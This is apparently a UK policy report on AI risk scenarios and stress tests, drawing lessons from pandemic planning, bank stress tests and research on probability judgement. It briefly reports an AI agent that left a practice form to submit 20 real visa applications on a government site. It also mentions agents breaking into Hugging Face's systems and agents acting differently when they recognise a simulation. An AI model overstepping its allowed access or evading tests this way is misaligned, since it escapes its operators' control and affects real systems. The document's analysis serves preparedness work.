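The Cabinet Office should own the national entry for the agent failure, because it can bring departments together and already shares the lead on emergencies that affect the whole country. AISI should supply the evidence about what AI systems can do. The pensions ministry should own the part about paying pensions without its supplier, since nobody else can rehearse that. A Cabinet committee can settle disputes between these bodies, but it would be a poor owner because its members have other jobs and no single official is accountable for a missed deadline.

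A scenario's owner also needs access to information, which is a weak point in Britain. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of a legal power to examine models. AISI relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, so it may not see a model before release or learn of an incident. If a developer withheld its newest model, the owner would have to base the scenario on an older one.

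The committee also found that Britain has not defined which harms it considers acceptable, and argued that a government answerable to Parliament should do so. Stress tests depend on the same decision. If ministers have not decided how many days without pension payments the country should tolerate, an official will choose the test's pass mark for them.

The new law may not cover the ministry in the example. The Prime Minister's Office has promised tougher cyber rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, including a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It has promised only to review whether the rules should apply to government services. Days before that announcement, someone attacked the real Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state pension. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools.

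### What to keep secret

Besides the public register and the classified assessment, Britain has the AI risk register, which the public knows mainly through ministers' answers. The government has also announced Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, a large home defence exercise for 2027 on hybrid attacks on the UK. Ministers and hundreds of officials are likely to take part, but the precise scenario will stay secret.

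This is a good model for an exercise, where players should not know the script. It is less suitable for a scenario that stays in use for years, because officials can more easily neglect a plan when few people outside government can see when it was last updated. For example, the government has begun updating the "War Books", Britain's classified plans for a national crisis, under its current home defence programme, but the Cabinet Office dates the previous update to 2004, about two decades earlier.

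For each secret AI scenario, the government could publish the title, the owner, and the dates of the last revision and the last test. An attacker would learn almost nothing from an entry such as "loss of control over AI agents, revised March 2026, not yet tested", but an MP could see that the scenario was untested and ask why. Security-cleared experts from outside government should also read the full text, because the people who wrote it will find it hard to notice what they left out.

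### What the United States and the EU do

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats that could seriously set back civilisation over the next 30 years. The act also calls for a strategy to protect civilians and an exercise to test that strategy, which takes it beyond a risk register and closer to a stress test.

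RAND carried out the assessment for the department and published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers six hazards: supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. The geological and astronomical record gives a rough frequency for the first two, but there is no such record for AI, and RAND treated the likelihood of an AI catastrophe as highly uncertain. It described AI both as a hazard of its own, which could disrupt infrastructure and institutions or take power away from people, and as something that could make nuclear war and pandemics more likely or worse.

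That combination is more useful than Britain's public treatment because readers can see both the direct danger and its connections with other hazards. The main weakness is that the act requires a new assessment only every ten years, which is often enough for supervolcanoes but far too infrequent for AI.

US intelligence agencies publish a threat assessment every year. The 2026 edition describes threats in prose without scoring them, so analysts don't have to invent a probability for an AI attack, and annual publication keeps the description fairly current. But readers cannot easily compare threats, and the document does not assign each threat to a department that must prepare for it. An accident at an American AI company also fits poorly in an assessment centred on hostile states and groups.

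The US government has begun to build a separate channel for reporting AI accidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models tried to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic disclosed this in October. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. If the task force shares these reports with scenario writers, the United States could have better evidence for its scripts than Britain does.

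The European Union leaves much of this work to developers. It asks companies that sign its code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models to write scenarios for four risks: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers know their models best, but these scenarios are meant to help them decide whether a model is safe to sell. They do not show whether a country such as Portugal could still pay pensions after the model fails. The European Commission has promised a comprehensive EU-wide risk and threat assessment by the end of 2026, which would be a natural place for a public AI scenario.

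### How quickly an AI scenario goes out of date

The Government Office for Science devised its first set of AI futures in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later, in June 2026. Departments that first saw the scenarios in April 2025 were therefore reading work that predated most of the AI agents they were considering buying.

Officials can estimate how long a scenario will last if they decide how wrong they can afford to be about capability:

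Time until revision = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error)

Narayan cited a doubling time of five months for cyber tasks. If a cyber plan still makes sense when attackers can handle tasks four times as long, officials have two doublings, or ten months, before they need to revise it. If it makes sense only until task length doubles, they have five months.

Britain's official timetables are much looser. The guide says the government updates the National Risk Register "at appropriate intervals". The *Chronic risks analysis* says it is a snapshot and that a new edition will follow before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as the summer of 2029. Over four years, a five-month doubling time would multiply the length of the tasks by nearly 800. The trend may slow or stop, so that figure is not a sound basis for planning, but a four-year gap makes sense only to someone confident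 that the trend will end soon.

Some parts of a scenario go out of date more slowly than others. Two weeks without a pension will hurt a household as much in 2029 as in 2026. The cause, the speed of events and the number of organisations that depend on one AI service change much faster, and contact names can change within a day. Officials can therefore keep the same consequences for several years while revising the rest of the script, which also lets them compare a plan's results from one test to the next.

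### The lowest setting and the autumn of 2026

The 2026 futures already face a serious challenge. Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the lowest capability setting, which is supposed to be the minimum for 2030. In that setting, AI helps researchers but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the late 1970s, shows that additions and multiplications cannot compute certain algebraic quantities efficiently. On 4 December OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. In mathematics, AI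 had passed the supposed minimum for 2030 within six months of that minimum's publication.

A defender of the setting could reply that mathematics is unusually easy for AI because a computer can check a proof, whereas a new drug needs years of trials. Evidence from AI research partly supports this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

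The capability axis therefore combines abilities that have developed at very different speeds. The Government Office for Science should give separate scores for work that a computer can check, for open-ended research and for long tasks in messy workplaces. It can keep the two futures, because even if AI proves theorems better than any mathematician, organisations could still adopt AI slowly, as in Slow Burn, and attackers could still outpace defenders, as in Open Frontier.

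A department that has used either scenario should check whether its conclusions depend on the old minimum. Conclusions about a contract for handling benefit claims probably don't, because the ministry's main concern in Slow Burn was that agents would still need human help. The department should now retest any plan that relies on a hard mathematical problem staying unsolved, as some encryption does.

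### What should trigger a revision

Every scenario should have a fixed review date, which is the simplest trigger for a review, because officials may miss other signs that the scenario is out of date. Six months would be a reasonable limit for the parts that depend on AI capability. But with only a fixed date, a scenario could stay wrong for months after a major change, so officials also need a short list of events that bring the review forward.

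The AI Security Institute (AISI) already collects some of the evidence. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how models perform on simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a system copies itself onto other computers. It also covers the more basic skills that lead up to these dangerous abilities. Success on a simplified task does not prove that a model could do the real one, so it should prompt a review of the script but not automatically change the likelihood.

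Reports of attacks are a more direct measure of harm. Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, which is more than six times the monthly average for that period. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. Even if that explained half of it, officials would still have good reason to reconsider how many specialists would be free to help the pensions ministry.

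Incident reports are the most informative trigger and the easiest to miss. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that California officials judged the Hugging Face breach too small for the state's mandatory reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The public has learned of recent cases from researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and their victims. *Guardrails for growth* lists the absence of mandatory reporting as another of Britain's gaps. In October the government promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.

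Officials should revise a script whenever an incident, even a near miss, includes a step that the script treats as impossible or very unlikely. The harm an incident causes is a poor guide to what it can teach. The 20 visa applications did no damage, and the State Department processed none of them, but they showed that an agent may switch to a live government system when its practice version breaks. A scenario writer who had dismissed that step as far-fetched would have to reconsider it.

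The table proposes triggers for the agent failure. The thresholds are starting points that officials should adjust with experience.

| What officials watch | When they revise | What they reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of self-replication and AI research | A model completes a task that the script assumes no model can do | Whether a shutdown would stop the agents |
| Reports of AI-assisted attacks | A month's total reaches three times the average of the previous six | Likelihood, and how many specialists are free |
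| Incidents and near misses | An agent takes a step that the script treats as very unlikely | The trigger and the chain of events |
| Customers of a single AI service | The number passes the plan's breaking point, 280 in the earlier example | How many organisations fail together |
| Departments, suppliers and contracts | Any of them changes | Who has authority, and whom to call |

The November figure would have set off the second trigger twice over. The institute's letter would justify reviewing the first row even without a new test result, because it casts doubt on whether developers can control their next systems.

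Revising the scenario too often also does harm, because a ministry that gets a new version every month never finishes fixing the last set of weaknesses, and its staff stop reading the updates. The scenario's owner should be able to respond to a trigger with a one-page note explaining why the scenario still stands. A full rewrite is justified only if the change could cause a plan that passed the last test to fail, or alter which measure ministers should pay for.

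Somebody must also have a duty to respond when a trigger occurs. A letter published by UK Parliament shows that on 4 September, seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, the chair of the Commons committee was still asking ministers what they had concluded from it. If each scenario's owner had to publish a decision within 30 days of a trigger, MPs would know by that deadline whether the government had changed its plans.

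The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions is a chance to do this now. Burnham has ordered an investigation into the cause, an expert-led review of the lessons for other departments and a rapid check of cyber defences across government. Investigators could compare their timeline with the script, looking at how long the department took to notice the attack, whom it called first and which payments it could still make. Wherever the real department did worse than the scripted one, officials should change the script before using it to test another plan.

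## What pandemics and bank failures show about stress tests

Nobody can yet compare an AI scenario with a real AI catastrophe, but governments have run scenario tests for pandemics and banking crises, and both then happened. Britain rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in 2016 and faced a coronavirus in 2020. American and European supervisors have tested banks since 2009, and some banks got into serious trouble soon after passing a test or before their first one was due.

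### Britain's influenza scenario

The British government's 2011 pandemic strategy, the only one it had, was about influenza. It told planners to assume that up to half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those people would die if no treatment worked. For a population of about 60 million:

60 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 750,000 deaths

The public risk register of 2017 gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths for pandemic influenza. A separate entry for other new infectious diseases gave several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 has killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, even with lockdowns and vaccines. The influenza scenario was therefore severe enough, but the scenario for new diseases underestimated deaths by a factor of at least 2,000.

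A harsher influenza scenario would not have helped, because the plans depended on how influenza behaves. The government had stockpiled antiviral drugs that work against influenza and had little capacity to test people for a new virus and trace their contacts. On 18 February 2020, its scientific advisers noted that Public Health England, the health protection agency, could trace the contacts of five new cases a week, and perhaps 50 if it expanded. By March, cases were doubling about every three days. At that rate, a tenfold expansion gains very little time:

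3 days × log₂(50 ÷ 5) ≈ 10 days

Officials could have found this limit years earlier with a reverse stress test. They only had to ask how many cases a week would overwhelm the tracing teams.

The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and virtually abandoned its 2011 strategy as soon as Covid-19 arrived. The report identifies five major flaws in how the UK assessed risk. NHS Providers' summary, *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024), lists too much reliance on a single scenario first.

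Officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak before Covid-19. In February 2016, Public Health England ran Exercise Alice, a tabletop exercise about MERS, a deadlier coronavirus that had caused an outbreak in South Korea the year before. Participants asked for a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation and for a study of South Korea's response. But the exercise did not change the national strategy, which still focused on influenza. Adding a second scenario is of little use unless officials have to show that the main plan can handle it.

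### Exercise Cygnus and its unfinished findings

The much larger influenza exercise took place eight months later. According to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2017), Exercise Cygnus ran from 18 to 20 October 2016 and involved more than 950 people, including staff from 13 government departments, the health service and eight local groups of emergency planners. The UK government's *Annex A* (2020) gives its aim as "to test systems to the extreme". The scenario began seven weeks into a pandemic that could cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

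An evaluation of Cygnus published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) judged the command structures sound but the country's plans, policies and capability insufficient for a severe pandemic. One concern was that hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which might not be able to look after them. In spring 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people to care homes within a month, many without a test for the virus. Researchers disagree about how many deaths this caused, but officials had known for more than three years that the plan relied on care homes having room and staff.

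The government acted on some of the findings. It drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which it quickly adapted into the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. According to a report released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, it also ran Exercise Pica in September 2018 to examine family doctors and other primary care, which Cygnus had left out. But from late 2018, officials paused much of their pandemic work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The inquiry heard that they had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations by the time Covid-19 arrived.

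In October 2020 a minister told Parliament that the government had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). This does not contradict the inquiry's evidence, because a department can truthfully say it has acted on a recommendation once it has met to discuss it. The government published the Cygnus report only that month, four years after the exercise, so for most of that time outsiders could not ask about the 14 unfinished recommendations. The inquiry wants governments to publish each exercise's findings within three months and a plan for acting on them within six.

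### Treating the death toll as fixed

According to the ministerial statement, Cygnus was not designed to identify "what action could be taken to prevent widespread transmission". The 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, and because the exercise started in week seven, participants could not question that assumption. Planners worked out how many patients hospitals could treat and how many bodies mortuaries could hold, even though the government might have been able to reduce the number of patients and deaths.

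The assumption was more reasonable for influenza, which passes from person to person very quickly, than for a coronavirus. South Korea, which had expanded its testing and contact tracing after MERS, recorded about 900 deaths from Covid-19 in 2020, while the UK recorded more than 70,000. The two countries differ in many other ways, including travel patterns and how many infections they had before anyone noticed, so tracing does not explain the whole gap. Even so, policy affects the death toll too much for a plan to treat it as fixed.

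Officials had not considered how to stop the spread, so they had not tested the measures they eventually used. Hallett describes the legally enforced stay-at-home order of March 2020 as "hitherto unimaginable". Ministers had to decide on it without having rehearsed its effects on schools, jobs or people living alone.

The invented agent failure has the same gap, because it tests the ministry's plan only after the developer's safeguards have failed. A national government also needs a test that begins when a developer first sees its agents acting outside their instructions. That test would examine whether the developer has to tell anyone, who could order the developer to stop, and how many customers the agents would reach in the meantime.

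These three failures need different remedies. If officials relied on the wrong scenario, they can test the plan against several dissimilar ones. If they already have the right finding, another exercise will take time they could spend acting on it. If they treated the damage as inevitable, they need to start the scenario at an earlier point, when the damage could still be prevented.

The inquiry recommended that governments replace the single reasonable worst case with a wider range of scenarios, and consider how to prevent emergencies as well as how to deal with their consequences. In its January 2025 response, the UK government listed a single Cabinet committee for resilience, more outside challenge to the national risk assessment and a National Exercising Programme. In autumn 2025 it ran Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise that included the emergence and containment of the disease,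 which Cygnus had skipped. The wider changes to the risk assessment method are not due until 2027.

### Why the American bank test of 2009 worked

Early in 2009, investors could not tell which large American banks would survive the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest bank groups, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. They estimated each bank's losses over two years in a recession worse than most forecasters expected. To pass, a bank had to end the period with Tier 1 capital (shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses) equal to at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets. Common shareholders' money, the most reliable kind, had to equal at least 4% of those assets.

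Regulators published the results for each bank in May. Total losses could reach about $600 billion, and ten banks together needed another $75 billion of capital. They had six months to raise it, and the US Treasury had promised to supply whatever they could not get from investors. Nine raised their share without new government money, but the car-loan company GMAC needed the Treasury's help.

Publishing the results helped because investors learned something new from them. Donald Morgan and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later studied share prices around the test and found that investors had already worked out roughly which banks were short of capital, but not by how much. Supervisors had seen each bank's loan records and applied the same scenario to all of them, so their figures could be compared across banks, unlike the banks' own statements.

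The scenario was only moderately severe. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009, and the actual figure was 9.3%. The test still left the banks stronger because it gave each weak bank a specific sum to raise and a deadline. The resulting $75 billion of capital could absorb losses from causes the scenario had left out. The test was not the only cause of the recovery, since share prices had begun to rise two months before the results and the government was already guaranteeing bank debt.

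### The European test that Irish banks passed

European supervisors published the results of a similar test in July 2010. Only seven of 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. In November the Irish state, which had guaranteed its banks' debts, asked for an international rescue that came to €85 billion. The following March, Ireland's central bank published a new test of four banks, for which outside consultants had examined their loans in detail.

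| Test | Banks tested | Minimum capital under stress | Banks that fell short | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2009 | 19 | 6% Tier 1, including 4% common equity | 10 | $75 billion |
| European Union, July 2010 | 91 | 6% Tier 1 | 7 | €3.5 billion |
| Ireland, March 2011 | 4 | 6% core Tier 1 | 4 | €24 billion |

The two banks that had passed in July accounted for €18.5 billion of the Irish shortfall. Part of the difference came from a worsening economy and stricter requirements in 2011, including an extra capital buffer. But the European test had obvious weaknesses. It had no separate requirement for common equity, so banks could count weaker forms of capital towards the 6%. It counted losses on government bonds only if banks held the bonds for trading, although they held most of them for the long term. It also left out Anglo Irish Bank, which the state already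 owned and which became the most expensive Irish rescue.

European supervisors also had less money behind them. The US Treasury could cover any shortfall the American test found, but each European government was responsible for its own banks, and some of those governments were struggling to borrow. Announcing a large shortfall in one of those countries might have started a panic that nobody had the money to stop, so supervisors had a strong reason to prefer a mild test.

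### The rate rise missing before 2023

By 2022, American stress tests had become routine, and the main scenario was still a deep recession in which short-term interest rates stayed near zero. That year the Federal Reserve started raising rates, which passed 4.5% by early 2023. Bonds that banks had bought when rates were low lost much of their value. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, nearly as much as its shareholders' equity. In March 2023, its customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and regulators closed it the next morning.

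In the mid-2010s the Federal Reserve also ran a milder second scenario, which in some years included rising interest rates. A 2018 law removed the requirement for that scenario, so the tests became somewhat less varied just when low rates were encouraging banks to buy long-term bonds.

To catch Silicon Valley Bank in time, supervisors would have needed an earlier first test and a different measure of failure, as well as a scenario with rising interest rates. The bank had grown so fast that it was not due to take the Federal Reserve's test until 2024. Even if it had faced a scenario with rising rates, it might have passed, because the rules let a bank of its size leave unrealised losses on these bonds out of its regulatory capital. The capital test also did not measure how quickly depositors could leave.

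The Federal Reserve's review of the failure found that in 2022 the bank's own models showed it breaching its internal limit on interest-rate risk. Managers responded by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer, which brought the model's result back within the limit without reducing the risk. A ministry could do the same by deciding, after failing a test, that its security firm would probably arrive a day sooner. Officials should therefore fix the main assumptions and the pass mark before the test, and let only someone outside the team change them.

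### What carries over to AI

In 2009, regulators assumed that banks would lose 9.1% of the value of their loans over two years. They could see from records going back to the 1920s that this was worse than the losses of the Great Depression. Nobody can check an AI scenario this way. If officials assume that an agent failure disables 400 organisations, they have no record to judge whether that is mild or extreme.

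Capital also has no exact equivalent in AI risk. A bank can use the same capital to cover bad mortgages, fraud or a cyberattack, so supervisors do not need to predict the cause of a loss. The closest equivalent in an AI failure is the ability to run essential services without the affected systems. Paper records and a second payment route help whether the cause is a rogue agent, a criminal or a bad update. Similarly, the draft influenza bill was useful because ministers needed many of the same emergency powers for a coronavirus, while the influenza drugs were useful only if the scenario was right. When there is so little history to learn from, governments should give priority to general preparations and spend less on measures that depend on one cause.

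The use of common data is easier to copy than it looks, because much of the data describes present conditions. A government could send every essential service the same form, asking how many of its systems AI agents can change, how long it could work without them and which firm would carry out repairs. Suppose 60 services each report a contract for a team of five specialists, all with the same firm, which employs 100 people. The firm has promised 300 specialists and is 200 short. Each service would have passed its own test, and only someone who compared the forms would notice the shortage.

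Publishing the results of AI stress tests needs more care than publishing those of bank stress tests. Naming a bank that lacks capital can prompt investors to provide it or depositors to withdraw their money, and in 2009 the US Treasury's promise of capital kept depositors calm. If a government names a hospital that cannot work without its AI supplier, it mainly helps attackers. It can instead publish how many hospitals failed and when they must fix the problem, and give the names only to auditors and a parliamentary committee.

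Hospitals need money to fix the weaknesses a test finds, almost exactly as banks did. Hospital managers who expect to pay for repairs out of their existing budgets have the same reason to prefer an easy test as European supervisors had in 2010. Ministers should set aside a repair fund before the test and tell the hospitals about it. Training responders takes time even with funding, so some repairs may need a deadline of years rather than the six months that banks had.

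Reverse stress tests partly avoid the problem of missing history. In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 110 banks each to write a scenario in which geopolitical events cut the bank's main capital ratio by at least 300 basis points, for example from 15% to 12% (Regulation Tomorrow, *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test*, 2026). Supervisors could use the same design for AI by asking each bank what sort of AI failure would do this much damage. The answers are hard to add up, however, and the ECB warns that the exercise is not comparable with its regular tests, in which all banks face the same scenario.

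### AI stress tests by financial authorities

By early December 2026, the Bank of England had announced a stress test with a scenario about frontier AI (the most capable models) but had not yet run it. Parliament had pressed for such testing. In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee noted that neither the Bank nor the Financial Conduct Authority ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told MPs that an AI-specific market stress test would be valuable, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026).

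The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability replied in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened, but agreed that stress tests were valuable and said staff were working to include AI in cyber and operational tests. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two scenarios of attackers using new AI tools, for firms to test themselves against.

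In July the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) set out three futures for AI and cyber risk. They differ in how fast AI improves, how quickly criminals and hostile states get hold of it, and how well firms adapt:

- In the best case, defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use them on a large scale, but constant software updates strain firms and cause some outages.
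- In the middle case, the largest firms protect themselves well, and the danger comes from smaller suppliers, shared software, energy and telecoms.
- In the worst case, the backlog of known but unfixed weaknesses rises sharply, suppliers cannot help all their clients at once, and disruption spreads through payments and trading.

The backlog is useful to supervisors because they can measure it now. The Bank cites figures from Anthropic, which by 22 May had used one of its models to identify 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them (about 7%) to the software's maintainers. Many of the others may be harmless or false alarms, but somebody has to check them. A test could use each bank's count of unfixed weaknesses, and the time it takes to fix one, as common data.

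All three futures are mainly about people using AI to carry out attacks. The Bank of England published them before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. The November edition of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups.

According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank will add a frontier AI scenario to its Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test in 2027. The test will examine how individual institutions and the whole sector respond to disruption and restore their services, and how the disruption could affect financial stability. A separate exercise in December 2026 will examine how the financial authorities would coordinate during several AI incidents at once. In earlier cyber tests, the Bank has asked whether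 firms could complete critical payments by the end of the day they were due. That is a good pass mark for the AI scenario too, because it does not depend on knowing the cause or probability of the failure.

Other authorities have tested less, or have ordered fixes without testing first. In July the ECB told the banks it supervises, including the European units of four large American banks, to fix AI-related gaps in their cyber defences by 31 October, according to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026). Ordering fixes without a test is sensible where the weakness is already known. In October the finance ministers of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, agreed to hold exercises on advanced AI, Japan's minister said. Kommersant's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026), a Russian report based on the Financial Times, describes a plan for simulated AI attacks on the largest banks.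 In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). These questions may reveal weaknesses, but they don't test whether a bank can control its AI agents.

Market crashes involving AI need a different sort of test. The Bank of England is working with 46 institutions on an exercise about private markets, meaning company loans and shares that do not trade publicly. Its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). This tests what happens if investors lose faith in AI, which is almost the opposite of traders handing too many decisions to it. The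 Bank was considering AI as an option for its next exercise of this type but had not decided by October.

The Bank is trying to create some of the missing evidence on that second danger. In Project Logos, it is working with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, to let AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Researchers can observe whether the agents all sell at the same time, and they can repeat a simulated crash as often as they like, which is impossible with a real one. But agents may behave differently when real money is at stake or when they recognise a simulation, so the results are better for finding possible failures than for estimating how often they would occur.

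Even if every bank in the 2027 test completed its payments by the end of the day, pensioners could still go without money because the pensions ministry's supplier could not produce a correct list of whom to pay. The Bank could cover this case by inviting the ministry and its supplier to take part, and by starting one version of the test with a payment file that nobody trusts.

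## How scenarios affect the judgement of the people who use them

Officials who spend a day on a scenario in which AI agents lock staff out of 400 organisations may come to think such a failure is more likely, even though they have seen no new evidence. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, and their results give strong reason for caution when using scenarios to estimate likelihoods. Other research suggests that scenarios can still improve planning.

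### How extra detail makes an event seem more likely

A flood with one particular cause cannot be more likely than a flood from any cause. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. In April 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 245 Canadian undergraduates (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Half estimated the chance that a massive flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000. The average estimate was 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for one caused by the earthquake.

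Professionals made the same mistake. That July the researchers questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of such a suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%.

An error of this size could change a spending decision. In the earlier costing of the agent failure, a larger response team at £20 million a year was worth funding if the yearly likelihood of the failure was above 0.5%. If vivid detail raised an estimate of 0.2% by the same factor as in Istanbul, the estimate would become about 0.7%, and ministers would fund a team that the original estimate did not justify.

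Different people judged the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The forecasters who read about Poland were reminded of how relations might break down, and the others may not have thought of it. If so, the lower estimate was the faulty one, which is an argument for using scenarios. But people also make the error when they see both versions side by side. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer cannot be right, but 58% chose it. When the second answer was instead that he had had a heart attack and a different man was over 55, the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and the share fell to 29%.

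Scenario writers deliberately supply this sort of explanation. The agent failure has six steps, from agents with wide permissions to people going without money or treatment. If each step is 70% likely given the one before, the chance of the whole story is:

0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12, or about 12%

A reader could find every step probable and still be wrong to expect the ending. If the writers add a seventh step that is also 70% likely, such as the engineer's mistake that caused the faulty update, the story becomes easier to believe, but the chance that all of it happens falls to about 8%.

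The same weakness leads people to trust their own plans too much. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. Suppose the ministry can pay pensions in a crisis only if six arrangements all work, and each is 90% reliable whatever happens to the others. The chance that the plan fails is:

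1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47, or about 47%

Most officials would probably guess much less. A reverse stress test helps here because it makes them look for the ways to fail.

Imagining an event may be enough to make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Students who also had to explain the result did not differ from those who only imagined it. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record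 did not differ, so the effect does not always appear, even in a simple task.

### How longer lists inflate estimates

Splitting an event into parts also makes it seem more likely, an effect psychologists call unpacking. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, argue that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. People usually give a higher probability to "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" than to "death from an accident", although the two mean the same thing. Unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely.

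Experts are vulnerable to this in their own field. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, chosen at random:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
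| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

Exactly one of these outcomes had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. The physicians overrated whichever outcome they were asked to judge. When 149 medical students judged only whether a similar patient would survive the hospital stay or die during it, their average probabilities for the two outcomes added up to 99%. The overrating arises when there are more than two possible outcomes, as there always are with AI.

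In another of these experiments, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford considered the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Doctors who saw two named diagnoses gave "none of the above" a 50% chance. Others saw three more diagnoses, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69% chance. A threat assessment that lists AI-enabled cyberattack, biological attack and "other" will probably also give "other" too low a probability.

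Lists can influence actions too. Redelmeier and colleagues described the same patient, who had a fever and a headache, to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned several more serious conditions.

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises by asking political experts to imagine a range of futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy (Econlib, 2006). Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts also became less accurate, because they had raised their estimates for events that did not happen.

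Scenarios did the most harm to the judgement of the open-minded experts whom Tetlock calls "foxes", especially specialists in the country concerned. Foxes normally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, but the hedgehogs dismissed the odder scenarios and so made fewer errors. Tetlock and Lebow (2001) similarly found, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, that experts with strong theoretical commitments are more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have turned out differently.

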